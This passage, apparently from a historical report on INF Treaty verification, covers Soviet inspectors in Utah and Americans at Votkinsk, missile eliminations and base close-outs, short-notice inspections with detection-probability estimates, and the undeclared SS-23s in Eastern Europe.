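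So many invitations followed that OSIA had to manage them. It passed each one to the Soviet team chief, who decided which to accept, and its staff drove the inspectors to the events and stayed with them. The Soviets spoke to service clubs and business groups, went to sports events, and visited a Unitarian church to answer questions about life in the Soviet Union. OSIA did not allow visits to private homes, which were probably much harder to supervise than public events.

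Harahan writes that when OSIA and other agencies answered Soviet requests at Magna, they tried to keep to the treaty and to treat the inspectors in the two countries alike. A security officer who wanted tighter rules at Magna therefore had to consider whether the Soviets would impose the same rules on the Americans at Votkinsk.

### Housing and daily life at the two plants

As at Votkinsk, the host built the permanent housing and the inspecting party paid for it. American officials offered two choices, and the Soviets picked a five-acre site in West Jordan, about eight miles southeast of Magna. The complex cost $1.6 million, or about $53,000 for each of its 30 residents. Soviet team chiefs received weekly briefings on the construction and visited the site under escort.

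The two groups moved into their new homes within about two weeks of each other, but the conditions were quite different.

| | Soviet inspectors in Utah | American inspectors at Votkinsk |
|---|---|---|
| First lodging | Apartments in Salt Lake City | A hotel in the city |
| Permanent housing | Apartments on five acres, about eight miles from the plant | Three dormitories in a compound of two and a half acres beside the plant |
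| Recreation | Clubhouse, swimming pool, spa, jogging path and tennis court | Recreation space in the office building, and a sauna |
| Length of stay | Two to three months in 1988, four weeks by 2001 | Nine weeks followed by three weeks off, under the contractor's 1988 plan |

Jerry Porter, who led the Hughes contractors at Votkinsk, planned for his staff to work seven days a week. They could not bring their families, and they assumed the Soviets would watch their every move. More than 300 Hughes workers still sent him résumés. Porter said in the Los Angeles Times' *25 Technicians 'Willing to Sacrifice' Will Go to the Soviet Union* that he could have found better technical people, but he chose recruits who were patient and easy to get along with.

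Phyllis Sanders, the nurse whose letter Harahan reprints, called her stay at Votkinsk "the adventure of all adventures." She wrote of many restrictions, but also of dinners with Soviet officials at a country house in the forest and an Easter service in a Russian Orthodox church.

The full cost of hosting the Soviets at Magna is unclear. The $1.6 million did not include the fence, the portal road, employee training or the escorts' pay. GAO found that agencies did not always record their treaty spending separately, and that the available figures omitted the salaries of full-time military staff and some civilians. Magna had roughly one escort for every inspector, so salaries would have been a large part of the total.

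### The fear of espionage

Before the inspections began, American officials assumed that each side would try to learn more than the treaty allowed. They cited a Soviet visit to American aircraft plants several years earlier. According to a defector, the visitors wore shoes with adhesive soles to pick up metal filings, which gave Soviet experts valuable information about the alloys in the aircraft. Experts told the Los Angeles Times in January 1988 that Soviet inspectors would probably look for stealth technology, radar and advanced computing, and that even an efficient factory layout could be useful to the Soviets.

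Experts disagreed about which country would gain more from the inspections. William Harris of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, expected the Soviets to collect more information but thought the Americans would benefit at least as much. In his view, each new fact about the Soviet Union was worth more because the United States already published a great deal about itself. Another expert thought the United States would lose more than it gained because its technology was more advanced.

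Hatch predicted that the Soviet inspectors would be trained intelligence agents, while the Americans would send hired technicians. In the Los Angeles Times' *Increase in Espionage Feared*, an American intelligence official similarly described ten Soviet inspectors who visited a former cruise missile launcher plant in San Diego as some of the KGB's best. He promised that there would be "FBI agents hanging from the rafters."

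One worry at Magna was that an inspector might build a listening device with parts from the local Radio Shack, an electronics store. Escorts could not easily have prevented this, because they had no right to accompany inspectors inside their living quarters. OSIA had a deputy director from the FBI, but Harahan's chapter on the two plants does not describe any FBI surveillance in Utah.

Soviet team leaders also returned to Magna repeatedly. Nine officials shared 18 tours between July 1988 and May 1991, and Samarin served four of those tours, according to a list in Harahan's history. Their repeat tours gave the teams experienced leaders, but would also have helped anyone trying to cultivate local contacts or study the plant over several years.

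Neither Harahan's chapter nor the Deseret News article on the inspectors' departure in May 2001 mentions a case of espionage at Magna. Amy Fielding, a spokeswoman for the agency that had by then taken over OSIA's work, said relations had become more cooperative over the 13 years, and Hatch also praised the monitoring. The lack of a reported case is some evidence that the worst fears were wrong, since a serious scandal would probably have become public. But it does not rule out spying that the FBI missed or preferred not to discuss. GAO's published review of the treaty was itself an unclassified version of a secret report.

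The inspectors watched every vehicle that left the plant and measured the largest loads. From this they could have worked out, without breaking any rules, how many large rocket motors Hercules was shipping and when, even for missiles that the treaty did not cover. The United States had accepted this loss of secrecy when it agreed to monitoring. Only Soviet or American intelligence files could show whether the inspectors learned much more.

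## Watching missiles destroyed and bases closed

While the monitors at Votkinsk and Magna looked for new missiles, other inspectors watched each country destroy the ones it already had. With a few exceptions, neither side could eliminate a missile, a launcher or a piece of support equipment unless a team from the other side was present. According to the Federation of American Scientists, OSIA sent 129 teams to the Soviet Union for this purpose between 1988 and 1991.

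The inspectors had to check that each object was a real missile and that nobody could repair or reassemble its remains. Baseline inspectors had mostly accepted the host's word about what was inside a sealed canister. A country could therefore have declared its full stock, destroyed some dummies and kept the real missiles, so the inspection just before the destruction was as important as the destruction.

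### Methods of destruction

The Elimination Protocol set out a procedure for each type of item. According to the U.S. State Department edition, the Soviet Union could destroy the SS-23, a solid-fuel missile, by blowing it up or burning its stage. It then had to burn, crush, flatten or blow up any fuel, nozzle or motor casing that survived. The Soviet Union used explosives on most of its solid-fuel missiles. The United States bolted its Pershing motors to a stand, burned out the fuel and crushed the empty casings.

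Launchers were harder to destroy convincingly because much of a launcher is an ordinary heavy vehicle. For the SS-12 launcher, Soviet workers had to remove the mechanism that raised and fired the missile and cut its parts roughly in half. They could not cut at assembly joints, because the pieces could then be bolted back together. They also had to cut off at least 1.10 meters of the chassis behind the rear axle. The protocol did not require them to destroy the rest of the truck, so the Soviet Union could presumably reuse it.

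American workers at Hausen, in West Germany, cut up Pershing II launchers with acetylene torches. The first nine had cost $830,000 each and were to be sold for scrap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Under INF Treaty Terms, Starts Dismantling Launchers in W. Germany*. Hand-held power saws were enough for cruise missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Begins Cruise Missile Destruction* describes 11 Soviet inspectors sitting on bleachers at an Arizona air base in October 1988, as work began on destroying 41 missiles, 41 canisters and seven launchers.

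Each side could also destroy up to 100 intermediate-range missiles by launching them, but only in the first six months. The Soviet Union launched 72 SS-20s from two bases in Siberia, and the United States launched none. Because the treaty banned flight tests, the protocol restricted these launches to keep them from serving as tests. The launching side could not collect data from the missile, except unencrypted data needed for safety, or use it as a target for a missile interceptor. Every stage had to ignite, and at least six hours had to pass between launches.

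The inspectors' checks varied with the method.

| Method | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burning or exploding a missile | Compare the number and type of missiles with the owner's notice | Watch the burn or explosion | Confirm that no usable fuel, nozzle or casing remains |
| Launching a missile | Identify the type by sight | Watch from a safe distance | Sign a record of the type and number, since there is nothing left to examine |
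| Cutting up a cruise missile | Compare the number and type with the notice | Watch the cutting | Confirm that the airframe, wings and tail are each in two pieces |
| Cutting up a launcher | Compare the number and type with the notice | Watch the cutting | Check the position of the cuts and the length removed from the chassis |

Some items could be eliminated without inspectors watching. Each country could put up to 15 missiles, 15 canisters and 15 launchers on public display, after removing the fuel and disabling the launching mechanisms. The other side then had 60 days to inspect them. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had 48 hours to report it, and inspectors could visit the site. This prevented a country from just claiming that a missing missile had been lost in an accident.

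### Warheads and guidance parts

The owner did not have to destroy a missile's nuclear device or guidance parts. Richter writes that the owner removed them before the missile reached the elimination site, so the inspectors did not see them. The American warheads went back to the Energy Department, which stored the country's nuclear weapons. The owner did have to destroy the empty re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads as they fall through the atmosphere.

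The treaty does not explain why each side could remove the nuclear device and guidance parts before destroying a missile, but there were good reasons to allow it. Burning or blowing up a missile with a nuclear device inside would have been unsafe, and inspectors who watched technicians take a warhead apart might have learned how it was designed. The guidance parts could have revealed how the missile achieved its accuracy. Both sides probably also wanted to keep valuable components and nuclear material.

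Inspectors could not confirm how many warheads had existed, where they went or whether either country reused them. Under the treaty, each SS-20 counted as carrying three warheads, for a total of 1,962 on the 654 missiles. The Soviet Union could store all of them or put their nuclear material into other weapons, and the United States could do the same with its own.

The exception would also have helped a country that had hidden some missiles, since it could have kept the guidance sets and warheads from the destroyed ones as spares. However, it would still have needed missiles and launchers, and the inspectors were there to see both destroyed.

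### The first American eliminations

The United States destroyed its first missiles under the treaty on 8 September 1988, at the Longhorn Army Ammunition Plant in Marshall, Texas. At least 30 days beforehand, it had to tell the Soviet Union what it planned to destroy, how many items, and where and when the work would start. The Soviet Union had to give at least 72 hours' notice of its team's arrival. Unlike the notice for a baseline inspection, this notice included the site, which didn't need to be kept secret because the host had chosen the date and place.

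The Soviet Union sent 12 of the 20 inspectors it was allowed, led by Colonel Nikolai Shabalin. At an elimination site, the host had to give inspectors a schedule of the work, which they could compare with the notice sent a month earlier. Shabalin's team made a preliminary inspection of two missile stages and watched workers bolt them to the test stands. A photograph from another elimination at Longhorn shows a Soviet inspector reading the scales before a Pershing II was destroyed. Weighing was a useful check against dummies because fuel makes up most of a solid-fuel stage's weight.

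The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Destroys 1st Nuclear Missiles* reported that a Pershing II motor burned first, shaking the ground for 58 seconds, and that a smaller Pershing I followed. GBH's catalog entry for film of the event, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Pershings Destroyed*, also lists one of each, so Harahan is probably mistaken in identifying both stages as Pershing IAs. After the firings, a hydraulic compactor crushed a spent casing, and George Bush, then vice president, received a piece of it.

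If inspectors saw workers departing from the protocol, they could remind the escorts that it had to be followed strictly. After the work was finished, the inspectors recorded the elimination of each item in the signed report. The owner then had 48 hours to send a notice of what it had destroyed, where, and when. A missile counted as eliminated only after this notice, so both governments could subtract it from the same total.

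Most eliminations took longer than this one and attracted less attention. Lieutenant Colonel Stephen Boyd of the US Air Force, who escorted Soviet teams in the western United States, planned on about ten days for each. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Eliminating the INF Missiles*, he recalls that Soviet inspectors at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona twice found equipment that did not look as they expected. Some training missiles differed from the rest, and some canisters were 20 inches shorter than those in the treaty's photographs.

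Boyd inferred that the inspectors suspected the United States had more models of cruise missile than it had declared. The Americans spent about an hour explaining that the training missiles served different purposes. The inspectors noted in their report that the training missiles were not all alike, but did not call the differences an ambiguity under the treaty. This let them raise a possible problem without accusing anyone of cheating, and their government could still pursue it later.

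### The elimination sites

The two countries used 12 elimination sites, eight of them Soviet and four American. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Elimination Inspections* lists what each country planned to destroy at each of its sites.

| Site | Items |
|---|---|
| Kapustin Yar, southern Russia | SS-20 missiles, by explosion |
| Chita and Kansk, Siberia (two sites) | SS-20 missiles, by launching |
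| Saryozek, Kazakhstan | SS-12 and SS-23 missiles |
| Lesnaya, Belarus | SS-4 and SS-5 missiles |
| Jelgava, Latvia | SSC-X-4 missiles and launchers |
| Stan'kovo, Belarus | SS-12 and SS-23 launchers |
| Sarny, Ukraine | SS-20 launchers |
| Longhorn, Texas | Pershing IA and some Pershing II missiles |
| Pueblo, Colorado | The other Pershing II missiles and some launchers |
| Davis-Monthan, Arizona | Cruise missiles and their launchers |
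| Hausen, West Germany | Pershing II launchers |

Burning rocket motors in the open created a pollution problem. Colorado's health department allowed the Army to burn motors at Pueblo only when a west wind of at least 4 miles per hour would carry the exhaust away from the city. When the first two motors were ready in December 1988, the Army had to wait 25 minutes because the air was too calm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). On his map of the American sites, Harahan describes the weather as constraining Pueblo's whole schedule.

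The Army tested a demolition site by burning a rocket motor just before the treaty took effect. In the Los Angeles Times' *Rocket Motor Burned to Test Demolition Site*, an official explained that any later test would have counted as an elimination and required 30 days' notice and Soviet witnesses.

### Results by year

The table shows how many missiles of each type the two countries had destroyed by the end of each treaty year. The figures are Harahan's, and the completion dates come from his history and the On-Site Inspection Agency.

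| Missile | By June 1989 | By June 1990 | By May 1991 | Last missile destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-20 | 192 | 454 | 654 | 12 May 1991 |
| SS-12 | 600 | 718 | 718 | 25 July 1989 |
| SS-23 | 0 | 239 | 239 | 27 October 1989 |
| SS-4 | Fewer than 149 | 149 | 149 | 22 May 1990 |
| SS-5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 16 August 1989 |
| SSC-X-4 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 5 October 1988 |
| BGM-109G | 130 | 220 | 443 | 1 May 1991 |
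| Pershing II | 34 | 106 | 234 | 6 May 1991 |
| Pershing IA | Fewer than 169 | 169 | 169 | 6 July 1989 |

Harahan's table lists all the SS-4s and Pershing IAs as eliminated by June 1989, which cannot be right if the last of each were eliminated on the later dates he gives.

Both countries met the 18-month deadline for shorter-range missiles, though the Soviet Union did not begin destroying its 239 SS-23s until the last six months. The treaty also limited each side, by 1 November 1990, to enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 200 warheads, so that neither would be left with a large force after the other had given up most of its own. The United States could keep up to 200 missiles, which had one warhead each, but the Soviet Union could keep only 66 SS-20s, which had three each. The Soviets began the third treaty year with 200 SS-20s, so they had to destroy at least 134 in five months.

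The last missiles had to be destroyed 15 days before the three-year elimination period ended, which left time to deal with any remaining re-entry vehicles. On 12 May 1991 a Soviet crew at Kapustin Yar crushed two SS-20 front sections and then blew up the last two missiles. The United States had sent a full team of 20, including OSIA's director. Soviet workers cut up the last SS-20 launchers at Sarny on 28 May, four days before the elimination period ended.

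### Closing the bases

The two countries also had to close the places where they had kept, repaired, tested and built the missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections* lists three conditions for closing a site:

- The owner had to remove all the missiles, launchers and support equipment.
- It had to destroy the structures built specially for them, such as shelters and launch pads.
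- All production, testing, training, repair, storage and deployment of the banned missiles had to stop there.

Workers had to take down each missile shelter, dig up or blow up its foundation, and then leave the ruins visible to satellites for six months or until inspectors had visited. Ordinary buildings could stay. At Hranice in Czechoslovakia, a former SS-12 base, the Czechoslovak army had already taken over the barracks when American inspectors came in July 1988. The inspectors checked the vehicle pool, the training area, some of the army's vehicles and a former combat position in the countryside.

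A site's owner announced its closure at least 30 days ahead. The other side had 60 days from the scheduled closure date to carry out a close-out inspection. If it did not send a team, the site counted as closed when the 60 days ran out. In practice, both countries inspected every site that the other announced as closed.

The treaty required each side to destroy its shorter-range missiles and their launchers at separate sites at least 1,000 kilometers apart, so that neither side could assemble a usable force at an elimination site. Closing a base could involve moving weapons thousands of kilometers. On 1 July 1988 one train left Novosysoyevka, an SS-12 base near the Pacific coast, with 14 launchers and four transporter vehicles for Stan'kovo, 7,200 kilometers away. Another took 20 missiles 4,200 kilometers to Saryozek, and the remaining 17 missiles left within a week.

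Lieutenant Colonel Nicholas Troyan's team inspected the empty base on 1 October. The team had already spent about two weeks at Saryozek watching SS-12s being destroyed, possibly including some from Novosysoyevka, and another two weeks at Kansk. By the time the inspectors returned to Washington, they had traveled more than 37,000 kilometers.

### The number of sites closed

Harahan counts 130 Soviet sites, made up of Votkinsk and the 129 that American teams visited in the summer of 1988. The 129 included missile bases, depots, repair sites and elimination sites, as well as six training sites, three launcher factories and two test ranges. The United States had only 31 sites, partly because it had fewer missiles and partly because it kept them on a few large bases. Comiso, in Italy, held 108 cruise missiles, while many SS-20 bases held nine missiles or fewer. Richter counts 34 American sites,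 but he probably counts some twice, because he lists support sites by missile type and some handled both kinds of Pershing.

The United States declared all 31 of its sites closed by 31 May 1991. It had closed seven in the first treaty year and none in the second, which left 24 for the last year. The Soviet Union had to close its sites by the same deadline. Close-out inspectors could not enter missile production plants such as Votkinsk.

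| Treaty year | American close-out inspections | Soviet close-out inspections |
|---|---|---|
| June 1988 to June 1989 | 50 | 7 |
| June 1989 to June 1990 | 36 | 0 |
| June 1990 to June 1991 | 47 | 24 |
| Total | 133 | 31 |

The last row of yearly figures includes some inspections made in the summer of 1991 at sites that had closed just before the deadline. The total of Soviet inspections matches the number of American sites, but the American total is slightly higher than the number of Soviet sites, and Harahan does not explain why. OSIA's later status report gives lower totals of 100 American and 27 Soviet close-outs. It may omit the visits in the summer of 1988 that served as both baseline and close-out inspections, but only 16 of these were American, so omitting them would explain only part of the difference.

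A close-out inspection could show only that the missiles were gone at the time. Inspectors could return at short notice to closed sites, including some SS-20 bases that the Soviet Union converted for the SS-25.

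## Short-notice inspections and what the regime could miss

After the baseline inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union could return to each other's declared sites at short notice to check that no banned missiles had appeared there. This right lasted from 30 August 1988 to 31 May 2001. Each side could make 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, or 185 in all.

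A country that kept banned missiles at a declared site risked an inspection at any time, but the treaty gave inspectors no right to go anywhere else it might hide them.

### Which sites were open

Article XI of the treaty opened missile bases, depots, repair sites, training sites, test ranges and launcher factories to short-notice inspection (Reagan Library, 1987). Inspectors could also return to such sites after they had closed. Short-notice inspections did not cover missile factories or missile destruction sites.

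Research launch sites were closed to inspectors too. Each side could launch rockets that might otherwise have counted as banned missiles from up to 35 fixed launchers at these sites, provided that it used the rockets only to test other equipment and gave ten days' notice of each launch. Richter counts 11 American sites and two Soviet ones, so the exemption was probably worth more to the United States.

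Neither side could use more than half of its yearly quota of short-notice inspections in any one basing country. The Soviet Union therefore could not use its whole quota in West Germany, where the United States had stationed its Pershing II missiles.

### Keeping the destination secret

An American team gathered at Frankfurt or at Yokota Air Base, near Tokyo, to collect its equipment and final instructions. As in a baseline inspection, the team chief named the site only after the plane landed, and the Soviets then had nine hours to get the team there.

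A team's choice of airport still narrowed down which site it might inspect. According to Harahan, a team that landed in Moscow could choose among 72 sites in the western Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union had declared only one missile base in Czechoslovakia, so if a team announced that it was flying to Prague, its hosts could guess where it was going.

The nine-hour limit was also demanding for the hosts. Soviet teams that landed at Dulles airport, outside Washington, could choose among five sites in the eastern half of the United States, and only the one in Maryland was within easy reach by road. The US Air Force kept transport aircraft available to reach the others.

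A side could have only one team at an active site and one at a closed site at a time. After a short-notice inspection, the team had to return to the airport and leave the country within 24 hours, whereas a baseline team could travel straight to another site. The United States therefore could not check a group of neighboring bases on the same day. The Soviet Union could have moved hidden missiles from one base to another between visits, although satellites might have detected each move.

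### Inspecting SS-25 bases

At former SS-20 bases that now held SS-25s, American inspectors could examine the missile canisters only from the outside, but they could use a radiation detector to check that none held an SS-20. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons, particles emitted by the nuclear material in a warhead.

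In the summer of 1989 Commander John Williams, who had led the measurement of Soviet missiles a year earlier, took a team to one base with SS-20s and another with SS-25s. The team measured the neutrons coming from the canisters at each base, and its Soviet escorts confirmed the results. Later teams used these results as a baseline for their own readings.

Under the memorandum that the two governments signed in December 1989, inspectors accepted a missile as legal if its reading was within 50 percent of the earlier measurement. The Soviets had to open the canister if the difference was larger. If every warhead gave off about the same number of neutrons, an SS-20 would have produced three times the reading of an SS-25, far outside the margin.

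The memorandum also let the inspectors choose one SS-25 canister at random on each visit and have it opened, whatever the readings were. The original protocol had not given them this right. It helped because an SS-20 carrying only one warhead might have passed the neutron test. At a base with nine missiles, however, opening one canister at random would have had only a one-in-nine chance of finding a single disguised SS-20.

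### The record of the visits

Each country used all 60 of its short-notice inspections in the first three years, and none of these visits lasted longer than the normal 24 hours. After May 1991, inspectors visited only to confirm that former missile sites were still free of banned activity. Richter reports no major problems with these later visits.

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its INF sites were left in several countries. According to a State Department statement published by the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, the United States recognized 12 successor states as parties to the treaty, six of which had sites open to inspection. Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan divided the inspections of American sites among themselves. The Baltic states did not become parties, although the Soviet Union had kept several INF sites there.

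By the time inspections ended, the United States had carried out 851 of all types and the Soviet Union and its successors 540, according to the State Department's fact sheet of May 2001. These totals are hard to reconcile with the quotas. Richter puts the American total at just over 400 in May 1991, and the treaty allowed only 125 more short-notice visits after that. The difference is probably due to how the continuous monitoring at Votkinsk was counted.

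The American government did find Soviet violations at declared sites. Besides the delay in scanning at Votkinsk, the 1993 report excerpted by Hafemeister lists five others:

- The Soviets moved missiles on their launchers nearly 200 times, although the treaty allowed this only at repair and elimination sites.
- Their first declaration contained errors, which they corrected in the summer of 1988.
- They moved training launchers without notifying the United States.
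- Two SS-12 missiles were still at the Saryozek missile base when they should have been gone.
- Some SS-20s and launchers stood for short periods just outside the boundaries of two elimination sites.

These minor violations suggest that the United States could notice fairly small irregularities involving places and movements that the Soviets had to report.

### The odds of finding hidden missiles

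The inspection quota was small compared with the number of Soviet sites. Suppose the Soviet Union had hidden missiles at one of its 130 declared sites, and American teams visited 20 different sites a year, chosen at random. Their chance of visiting the right site would have been 20/130, or about 15 percent, each year. If they made a new random selection every year, their chance of finding the missiles within three years would have been 1 − (110/130)³, or about 39 percent.

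The odds improve quickly when the violation is spread over more sites. With three violating sites, the chance of missing all of them in one year would have been

(110/130) × (109/129) × (108/128) = 0.60,

so the inspectors would have had about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one.

| Location of the hidden missiles | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance of discovery in three years |
|---|---|---|
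| One declared site | 15 percent | 39 percent |
| Three declared sites | 40 percent | 78 percent |
| Ten declared sites | 82 percent | More than 99 percent |
| Any number of undeclared sites | Zero | Zero |

These figures depend on the missiles staying in place all year, the inspectors recognizing them, and every site being equally likely to receive a visit. They are also based on all 130 sites, but only 121 were open to short-notice inspection, because Votkinsk and the eight elimination sites were not. Using 121 raises the chance for a single site from 15 to about 17 percent.

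The smaller quotas of later years would have raised the cumulative chance of a visit more slowly. Over the full 13 years, a single violating site would have had about a 78 percent chance of at least one random visit. The 185 visits were more than enough to cover every site once, but going through the list in order would have been a mistake, because the Soviets would have known that a site was safe from further visits once the inspectors had been there.

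### What intelligence added

American officials could use intelligence to choose which sites to inspect. If satellite pictures had narrowed their suspicions to 40 sites, including the violating one, 20 visits in a year would have given them a 50 percent chance of finding it. A defector who named the base could have made discovery almost certain, provided the missiles were still there when the inspectors arrived.

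*An Assessment of the Utility of On-Site Inspection for INF Treaty Verification*, an early-1980s study by Baker, Hart and Doherty for the Defense Nuclear Agency, had already recommended using inspectors to supplement satellites rather than replace them, because an inspector's access always depends on the other side's cooperation. They thought inspectors could clear up ambiguous satellite evidence, deter cheating and sometimes detect it. A separate volume of the study developed a mathematical strategy for choosing where to send a limited number of inspections.

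Deterrence also depends on what a cheater stands to lose. Even at a 15 percent yearly risk of being caught, a few extra missiles would hardly have been worth endangering the Soviet Union's talks with the United States on long-range weapons and a treaty that removed the Pershing IIs from West Germany. The risk would have deterred a leader much less if the missiles were at an undeclared site, where only intelligence could find them.

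### How many SS-20s were there?

The United States never had its own exact count of Soviet missiles to compare with the Soviet declaration. Analysts counted launch canisters and the garages that housed them by satellite, so they had to guess how many spare missiles the Soviets had. The Heritage Foundation reported in August 1987 that estimates ranged from one to five spares per launcher.

The Soviet Union destroyed 509 SS-20 launchers. One spare missile for each launcher would have made a total of 1,018 missiles, and five spares for each would have made 3,054. The Soviets declared 654, or fewer than one spare for every three launchers. Either the American estimates of spare missiles were too high or the Soviets had hidden at least several hundred missiles.

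Inspectors could not settle this question because baseline teams saw only the declared sites, and the monitors at Votkinsk arrived after the Soviets had built the missiles.

The estimates of spare Soviet missiles were probably too high. Satellites could not see most of the supposed spares, so the estimates must have depended heavily on assumptions about how the Soviets planned to reload their launchers. American estimates of the SS-23 were too low. The Pentagon's *Soviet Military Power 1988* put the number at over 75, while the Soviets declared 200 in December 1987 and raised the figure to 239 by the time the treaty took effect.

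The American list of violations from 1993 also contains no sign of hidden SS-20s. By then many of the old SS-20 bases were in independent Belarus and Ukraine, whose governments had little reason to keep such a secret for Moscow. Several hundred large missiles would have been difficult to hide through the Soviet collapse, though the lack of evidence does not prove that the declaration was complete.

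### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviets had left some SS-23 missiles out of their declaration. In February 1990 East Germany's reformist government announced that it had 24 of them and would scrap them. The United States then asked the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, whether they had any.

In March Czechoslovakia said it had 72 missiles, and the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990) reported that some American officials were not sure what kind they were. In fact, 72 was the total for three countries. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) says the Soviet Union had given 24 each to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria about two years before it signed the treaty.

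The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, so these 72 were almost a quarter of all known missiles of the type. The United States identified some of them by satellite only after the East German announcement. American inspectors had visited East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988 to inspect Soviet bases, but they had no right to search the local armies' depots. In late December 1988 Lajoie told a Latvian newspaper that the treaty was being fulfilled "irreproachably," which was accurate for what his inspectors had been allowed to see.

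Moscow replied that it had done nothing illegal, because it had transferred the missiles before the treaty was signed and the three countries that now owned them were not parties to it. American officials thought Moscow's dates were probably accurate but accused the Soviets of bad faith. During the negotiations, Moscow had insisted that West Germany give up its American-made Pershing IA missiles, without mentioning that its own allies had missiles in the banned range. A senior American official told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the Soviets would look "bad on this, even conniving."

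According to a Senate report quoted by Hafemeister, American negotiators avoided the subject of missiles shared with allies partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershings. West Germany made its own promise, outside the treaty, to destroy its missiles, but nobody obtained a similar promise from Eastern Europe.

In September 1991 the American government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had probably violated the treaty. The legal argument was narrow and rested on the Elimination Protocol, which required each side to take back and destroy any re-entry vehicles it had supplied for an ally's missiles. The United States found that the Soviets had secretly run such a program with their allies and had probably not destroyed the re-entry vehicles as required.

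Some American officials thought the Soviets had kept quiet because they had lost track of the missiles. Others suspected that the Soviet military wanted friendly East European governments to hold them in reserve. If so, the plan failed when those governments fell in 1989.

Getting rid of the missiles took another 12 years. Germany destroyed the last East German ones in November 1991, and the Czech Republic destroyed its share in 1996. Bulgaria and Slovakia at first resisted American pressure, citing cost, the environment and national security. By 1997, however, the United States had secured the destruction of the parts that would have let the missiles carry nuclear warheads. Slovakia gave up its last SS-23s in 2000 and Bulgaria in 2002.

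### The critics and the reply

The affair gave critics their best evidence. Representative Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House intelligence committee, argued in *The SS-23 Issue* (1990) that the United States would have known nothing about the missiles if Eastern Europe's governments had not changed. He thought that new weapons were becoming smaller and more mobile, that the Soviets were getting better at hiding them, and that on-site inspection could make up for only a small part of this. He also accused American analysts of choosing the most innocent explanation whenever they found something suspicious.

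Before the treaty was signed, the Heritage Foundation had argued more generally that hidden Soviet missiles would be hard to find. The Soviet Union was vast, an SS-20 could fit in any tunnel or moderately large building, and a missile plant could look like an ordinary factory. American intelligence concentrated on a limited number of places and had taken about 18 months to notice a huge radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, whose location violated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. Heritage doubted that even a right to inspect suspect sites would solve the problem, since inspectors first had to know where to go.

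The usual reply is that a country can't use missiles hidden in a tunnel without launchers, trained crews, maintenance and a way to send orders. Crews have to practice with their vehicles outdoors, where satellites may see them. The country also has to test-fly missiles occasionally to check that old motors and electronics still work, and the treaty banned such flights. A single photograph of an SS-20 launcher on exercise after May 1991 would have been evidence of a violation.

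The usual American standard for verification is that it should detect a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, defined this standard during the hearings on the treaty. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that verification should also reveal patterns of smaller violations.

The reply is fairly convincing for a large, separate force of SS-20s, but weaker for a small one hidden among legal missiles. The Soviet Union still had SS-25 bases, crews and similar launchers, and it could legally test the SS-25, whose first stage resembled the SS-20's. Soldiers who trained with the SS-25 would have learned much of what they needed to operate the SS-20. This was a good reason to keep checking SS-25 canisters for years after the last declared SS-20 was gone.

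The SS-23s are a more direct problem for the reply. Three armies had them, and presumably kept them at bases and trained soldiers to use them, but American intelligence still did not recognize them. Satellites can photograph a base without showing which missile is inside a shed, especially if analysts are not looking for it.

Whether the 72 missiles met Nitze's test of military significance depends on their warheads. The Soviets said the warheads were conventional, but Soviet nuclear depots remained in East Germany and could have held nuclear ones for these missiles. NATO had given up its own missiles of that range. But 72 missiles were few next to the 1,846 the Soviet Union had destroyed, and they could not have replaced the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe. The critics were right that verification had failed to find the missiles, but they had less evidence for their claim that the Soviets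 could have kept a force big enough to undo the treaty.

Inspections of suspect sites, which the United States gave up when it dropped its "anywhere, anytime" proposal, would probably not have exposed the SS-23s, because nobody suspected they were there. Such inspections would have been more useful if a satellite or a defector had provided a location. Under the treaty, the United States could respond to such a tip only by watching from a distance or raising the matter in the Special Verification Commission, and the Soviets could then deny the allegation without letting inspectors in.

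### The end of inspections in 2001

Inspections ended on 31 May 2001 because the treaty limited them to 13 years. The negotiators had expected any hidden missiles to be obsolete by then. The inspection quotas declined for the same reason, since old missiles would become less reliable every year without flight tests.

By 2001 the inspectors were mostly revisiting places that no longer had anything to do with missiles. They had carried out 74 inspections at Germany's 12 former sites by 1998, mostly before June 1991, and 11 of the sites had passed to civilian use. When the inspections ended, the treaty's members received an illustrated book showing what had become of the German sites.

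The ban continued, and any member could still call a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, which had met 26 times by May 2001. The members also kept exchanging some treaty notifications, but they could no longer inspect a disputed site or object. Richter argues that this became a serious weakness after 2014, when the United States and Russia accused each other of violations and had no jointly collected data to settle the dispute.

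The American accusation concerned the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile that Russia Matters lists under its American name, SSC-8. INF-type inspections would probably not have caught it even if they had continued, because inspectors could visit only sites on the old lists and the monitors at Votkinsk were looking for ballistic missiles. An inspector who found one could have measured its canister but not its range, which determined whether it was legal. The United States would still have needed intelligence about its flight tests to show that the missile broke the treaty.

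## What START, New START and the CFE Treaty kept and changed

INF inspections ended in May 2001, but American inspectors stayed at the gate in Votkinsk until December 2009 under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). The United States and the Soviet Union signed START in July 1991 to limit long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Its successor, New START, lasted from February 2011 to February 2026. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in November 1990, limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons.

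Like the INF Treaty, all three treaties relied on inspectors. But they let each side keep some of the weapons they covered, so finding a missile or a tank did not necessarily mean there was a violation.

### What came directly from the INF Treaty

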